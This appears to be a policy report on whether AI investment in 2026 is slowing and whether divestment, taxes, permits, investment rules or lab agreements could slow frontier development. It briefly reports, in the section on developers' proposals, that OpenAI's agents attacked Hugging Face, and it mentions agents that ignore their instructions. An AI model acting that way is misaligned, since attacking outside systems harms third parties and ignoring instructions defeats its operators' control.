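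At the end of October, the four largest hyperscalers largely kept to their plans for 2026, although their older businesses were growing more slowly. Amazon's advertising revenue rose by 11%, its slowest growth since the company began reporting it separately in 2022, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after reporting its results. The older businesses help pay for the data centres, so weak advertising or retail sales could reduce AI investment even if demand for AI stayed strong.

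Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November and found that 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. Only 16% wanted companies to increase their capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. An AI bubble was named as the greatest unlikely but severe risk to markets by 34%, and a debt crisis at a hyperscaler by 31%.

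Fund managers also acted on these worries. The share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the share holding less, fell from 37% to 12%. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that this was the largest monthly fall since June 2006. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* adds that an index of chip-related shares had dropped 27% since early October.

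The managers were asked about a cut by any one company, so the 52% is not a forecast that total investment will fall. Microsoft had already lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. The other three companies could easily make up for a cut of that size.

A year earlier, similar warnings had proved premature. In November 2025, for the first time in two decades, most fund managers told Bank of America that companies were overinvesting. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reports that the bank's strategists called their note "Slow down, hyperscalers". The hyperscalers then planned to spend about 78% more in 2026 than in 2025.

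Borrowing conditions are worse this time. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and that long-term government bond yields reached their highest since 2002. It concludes that companies' ability to borrow, build and find power has become a bigger concern than demand. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) likewise reports that analysts were trimming their forecasts while companies renting out chips had customers lined up for years.

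Rules on data-centre construction could also slow investment after the US midterm elections. Hospodářské noviny's *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?* predicts that they would have little effect on sites already under construction but could slow expansion in later years. It interprets the fall in share prices as a sign that investors think capex growth has peaked.

AI-related shares moved in different directions in the following weeks. On 25 November, Anthropic's shares were trading well below their listing price of $83, but by 3 December they were at about $120, 45% above it. That night, news of OpenAI's weak sales sent Oracle's shares down by almost 5% and CoreWeave's by more than 7%. Investors were still willing to back a developer whose revenue had grown quickly, but they were becoming more wary of companies that depend on borrowed money and on OpenAI.

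Spending plans for 2027 will be better evidence of whether investment is slowing than share prices. Alphabet's plan is at least $95 billion above its 2026 guidance. That increase alone would equal more than half the growth UBS forecast for all the hyperscalers, so total spending would probably fall only if several of the others made large cuts.

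## Could investment be slowed on purpose, and would that slow development?

Investors who think AI is advancing too fast can sell their shares in the developers or refuse to buy new ones. Governments can restrict or tax spending on AI, and developers can slow their own work. These measures slow development only if they leave developers with less compute or make them use less of it for training and research.

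### Selling shares or refusing to buy them

If a pension fund sells its Anthropic shares to another investor, Anthropic loses no cash. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, describe two ways the sale could still affect a company. The new owner might vote differently, but someone who buys from a worried seller is probably less worried. The sale might also lower the share price and raise the cost of capital, the return a company must offer investors. Some projects would then no longer be worth funding.

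The size of that second effect depends on how readily other investors buy the shares. Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides give an approximation:

rise in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, about 6% a year. V is the fraction of the stock market that objecting investors avoid, and γ is the fraction of all investors' wealth that objecting investors own. ρ is the correlation between the returns of the avoided shares and the rest. When ρ is high, the two groups of shares are close substitutes, so other investors need little extra return to hold more of the avoided shares.

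Berk and van Binsbergen applied this to US companies excluded from a widely used index of socially responsible shares, with V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93:

6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

That is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $4.4 million a year on $100 billion of capital. If socially conscious investors held a third of all invested money, as industry groups claim, the effect would be 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that objectors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

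Volatility can make the effect larger for a single company than for a large group of companies, because the full formula also multiplies the result by the ratio of the avoided shares' variance to the market's. That ratio is about 1 in the original calculation. Suppose Anthropic makes up 2% of the market, its shares are three times as volatile as the market, and their correlation with other shares is 0.5. If investors with 10% of the money avoided it, its cost of capital would rise by 9 basis points. If investors with half the money did, it would rise by 81 basis points, enough to affect some investment decisions.

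The evidence from actual share prices is mixed. Berk and van Binsbergen found that joining the responsible index raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 0.24% change in the price of Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing would be worth about $195 million, enough to rent 11,000 to 13,000 H100e for a year at OpenAI's 2025 prices. Anthropic had around a hundred times that much compute at the end of 2025.

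Other researchers have found larger differences. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. Companies that scored one standard deviation lower had expected returns 0.13 percentage points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. But divestment may not be the cause, because investors may demand higher returns from low-scoring companies if they expect lawsuits or new regulation.

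Refusing to buy new shares is more direct, because the company receives less cash unless someone else steps in:

lost funding = money refused × (1 − fraction replaced)

If a fund refuses to invest $1 billion in a developer and other investors replace 90% of it, the developer loses $100 million, enough to pay for about 6,000 H100e for a year. Berk and van Binsbergen expect nearly full replacement for projects that look profitable. Anthropic's listing fits that expectation, since investors bought all its shares above the initial price range. OpenAI had more trouble raising money in late 2026, so a large investor's refusal would probably have cost it more.

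Refusing to invest should matter most when a company is unproven, when few investors can provide enough money, or when many investors lose confidence together. The last case is also the best argument for divestment as a public campaign. Ewers, Donges and colleagues (2019), in *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble*, modelled fossil-fuel investors and found that moral objections and fear of future climate policy could reinforce each other until the market reached a tipping point. The effect was strongest when strict policy seemed credible and close, so an AI campaign would be harder while the US government opposes a slowdown.

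### Staying in and setting conditions

Berk and van Binsbergen think a concerned investor can usually do more by buying shares and voting them. This advice doesn't fit Anthropic well, because its founders can outvote the public shareholders. A safety-minded investor who keeps their shares may have informal influence but can't force the company to delay a model.

Investors have more bargaining power before they hand over the money. SoftBank, for example, tied half of a 2025 investment in OpenAI to a restructuring. A safety-minded investor could release money in instalments, each paid only after an independent evaluator confirmed that the developer had met its safety commitments. The developer would accept if it found the conditions less burdensome than raising the money elsewhere.

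*A model of strategic sustainable investment* (2024) analyzes the equivalent case for pollution. A company that cares only about its finances may still cut emissions to attract investors who want lower emissions, and it must keep doing so for some time before they invest. According to the paper, this incentive is likely to weaken if the company can also raise money from ordinary commercial investors. Anthropic and OpenAI can, so safety conditions would work better if most large investors adopted them.

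Concerned investors can also pay for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that funding unprofitable but socially useful projects has more effect than refusing profitable ones, because no other investors are waiting to fund them. Independent testing and safety research are plausible examples. Funding them would not reduce developers' compute, but it could make development at the same pace less dangerous.

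### Taxes, permits and guarantees

A government can act on all the buyers in its territory at once. Suppose every government charged a 20% tax on new computing equipment, and buyers kept their total spending the same, tax included. Suppliers would then receive 17% less revenue. With the supply elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, buyers would get 6% less compute and pre-tax prices would fall by 11%. If the elasticity rose to 3 over several years, the loss of compute would grow to 13%. The tax would therefore have a small effect at first and a larger one as suppliers built fewer factories. A tax in only one country would also give companies a reason to build elsewhere.

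Governments can use permits to limit directly how much data-centre capacity is built. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that calls for a moratorium on data centres were "going mainstream" among House Democrats. A moratorium that spared sites already under construction would have most of its effect after a year or two, when the next sites would otherwise have opened. Owners could still replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings, and AI developers could outbid other customers for space in them.

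Governments can also withdraw subsidies or loan guarantees. The likely effect of losing a guarantee depends on whether lenders charge more or refuse to lend. In Anthropic's building programme, the best-protected chip debt cost 5.75% and the unprotected debt 8.5%. Paying off $34.5 billion over five years would cost about $8.1 billion a year at 5.75% and $8.8 billion at 8.5%, so a fixed budget would buy 7% fewer chips at the higher rate. If lenders refused, the project might not happen. Ending support would therefore affect a hyperscaler with its own cash much less than a small cloud company that cannot borrow without help.

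### A possible test in China

The United States already restricts investment in AI for reasons of national security. President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips* quotes a Treasury official who wanted to withhold the management advice and contacts that American investors bring, as well as their money.

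The outbound investment rules in force sort AI companies by what their systems do and how much compute was used to train them. Mondaq's *At Long Last, Final Rule For Outbound Investment Regulations Published* (2024) gives the compute thresholds.

| Chinese AI system | American investment |
|---|---|
| For military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
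| Trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, or for certain other sensitive uses | Investor must notify the Treasury |
| Other systems | Allowed |

Investors can still use certain exceptions for publicly traded securities.

The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications under the outbound investment rules in about 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That number covers deals investors reported, so it doesn't show how many they abandoned. Chinese developers could still raise large sums. Moonshot AI raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a year and a half after the rules took effect, though it might have raised more without them.

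Even a fall in Chinese funding would be hard to attribute to the rules, because the United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A developer that can't buy the best chips has less use for American money, and investors have less reason to offer it. Slower progress could come from either restriction. The timing doesn't separate their effects well either, since investors had almost 17 months' warning before the rules began.

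Comparing Chinese developers just above the threshold for the ban on American investment with those just below it could help separate the ban's effect from that of export controls, which affect both groups. But the larger developers need more chips, so the controls probably hurt them more. DeepSeek would provide little evidence about the effect of losing American investors, because its money came from its parent hedge fund.

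Congress put the programme into law in December 2025, and in October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much simpler rule for AI. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the rule would ban covered American investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or use. Even a company that builds a product on someone else's model could count as a developer. The Treasury said that no single threshold was "currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Any government that tried to restrict capital only for the most dangerous AI would face the same difficulty.

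The proposal has no effect yet. The Treasury asked for comments by 7 December 2026, and the law requires the new rules by 13 March 2027, according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. A near-total ban might produce a clearer change in funding than the present rules, but the chip controls would still complicate the comparison.

### Developers' proposals to slow down

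On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", but the letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

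Dario Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should slow the improvement of their models now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that:

- each developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes agreements difficult
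- democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones

Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting" training. He hoped to gain an extra year or two to study models that are now capable enough to reveal serious safety problems. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) lists five principles for legislation that he added in November, including risk assessments before training and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve its successor. If a developer finished such a model every six months, its researchers would have to use older models for a third to half of the time. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which would be about 8% of the same cycle.

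None of the five principles limits investment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while Amodei called for restraint. The two are compatible if the money pays for serving customers and for safety research. But Anthropic would also have more compute ready when it chose to speed up again.

The most common objection is that each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever the others choose. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Forlini (2026) adds in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that one refusal is enough to break an agreement, and that Meta, whose chief executive favoured moving fast, had caught up with the leaders. Inspectors can make an agreement easier to trust, but they have no way to force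 a company such as Meta to join.

Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed Muse for several months without asking competitors to do the same. His argument is strongest for faults that customers notice and weaker for a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed what the company could pay. Amodei also supports liability but thinks it is insufficient without regulation.

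Elon Musk backed Amodei's call but doubted that research itself would slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies might instead hold back new models from the public. Such a delay would reduce harm from misuse, but developers could keep using the models to build better ones.

The US government was a larger obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The September summit between the two governments produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of an agreement on pace.

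Other critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that companies would face real consequences for poor risk reports. He also says that laboratories have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

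### When money and chips go elsewhere

If private investors withdrew, state funds could replace some of them. Temasek already owns OpenAI shares, and MGX was expected to join OpenAI's latest funding round. A government that wants influence over AI may also accept a lower return than a pension fund would.

Chips can move to other buyers as well. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic account for 20% of world spending on compute and cut theirs in half, while everyone else spends the same. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, the price of compute falls by 7%. The two companies get 46% less compute, the others get 7% more, and the world total falls by only 3.5%. This could still slow frontier development if the others used the chips for advertising or ordinary cloud services, but not if Google or Meta used them to train equally capable models.

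Competition from China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical commentary. He wants an extra year or two, which is longer than that lead, so Chinese developers would probably catch up before the slowdown ended if they kept their present pace.

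AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft to preserve the American lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These arguments support a limited American slowdown. A long one would need Chinese cooperation, or evidence that Chinese developers can't advance much without American models.

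### When delayed spending comes back

Investors who hold back money for two years can spend it in the third, when better chips are available. The table compares steady spending with a path that has the same total but spends half the steady amount in each of the first two years and twice that amount in the third. In both cases, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year and the supply elasticity is 0.5.

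| Compute bought | Steady spending | Delayed spending |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 79 |
| Second year | 149 | 118 |
| Third year | 222 | 280 |
| Total | 471 | 477 |

The delayed path has 21% less new compute after two years, but slightly more by the end of the third. Researchers would also have had time to find better algorithms, so the first large training runs after the delay could bring an unusually big jump in capability.

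The jump would be smaller if chip makers responded to weak demand by cancelling factories, or if investors put the money into something else. The delay would still have some value even after a full recovery. Amodei's case depends on what researchers learn about safety during the extra time, and they would keep that knowledge when spending returned.

Pausing training while spending continues could produce a jump too. AI Futures Project warns that developers might prepare training data during a pause and use it as soon as the pause ends. Anthropic continued smaller research projects after it postponed its next large training run, and some of that work may improve the model when training begins.

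### Whether safety work would suffer first

A developer short of money has reason to protect work that will bring in revenue soon. Long-term safety research often won't, so a cut in capital could weaken a company's safeguards while only slightly slowing its model development. Competition makes this outcome more likely.

Money can help a company put more staff on safety. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. A company with less cash might have kept those people on its next product.

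However, safety work may need much less money than training a frontier model, so a developer that cancelled one very large run could keep its safety staff and still save a great deal. Zuckerberg's point about customers also applies, since a company that sells to banks and hospitals can't easily neglect reliability. But no frontier developer has yet shown which work it would protect in a severe funding shortage. A government that restricted capital could reduce the danger by requiring a minimum amount of safety research, but it would need inspectors inside the companies anyway.

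### Limits on compute use and training

Those inspectors could enforce limits on development itself. AI Futures Project compares several, each with weaknesses of its own.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute goes to outside customers | Developers can prepare data for later, and people can still make models cheaper to run |
| Shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the time gained comes before models are at their most dangerous |
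| Older models only | AI may help with AI research nine months after its training ends | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors may be wrong, and a government could favour some companies |

Under the rule on shares, only 5% of compute would remain for improving capabilities. Anthropic used about 66% for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. Some of that was safety and product work, so the cut would be at most about 13-fold. AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which makes the effective cut about 6.6-fold. It estimates that ten times the experimental compute gives 2.5 times the research output, so this cut would reduce output to roughly 47% of its former level.

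A limit on capital would have to be extreme to match that. Even if global spending on chips halved, the stock of AI compute would grow by about 50% over the next year. A rule on shares could reduce research compute within weeks, whereas most limits on investment would take a year or more to affect it.

Rules on use are also better targeted than a general limit on data centres, which would mainly affect users outside the frontier laboratories. The compute shares would apply only to frontier developers and would let them keep earning money from customers.

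Their disadvantage is that a government can undo them just as fast. If it dropped the 5% limit, developers could immediately use all their chips for research, including those added in the meantime. After the end of a long limit on investment, they would first have to order chips and find buildings with the power to run them.
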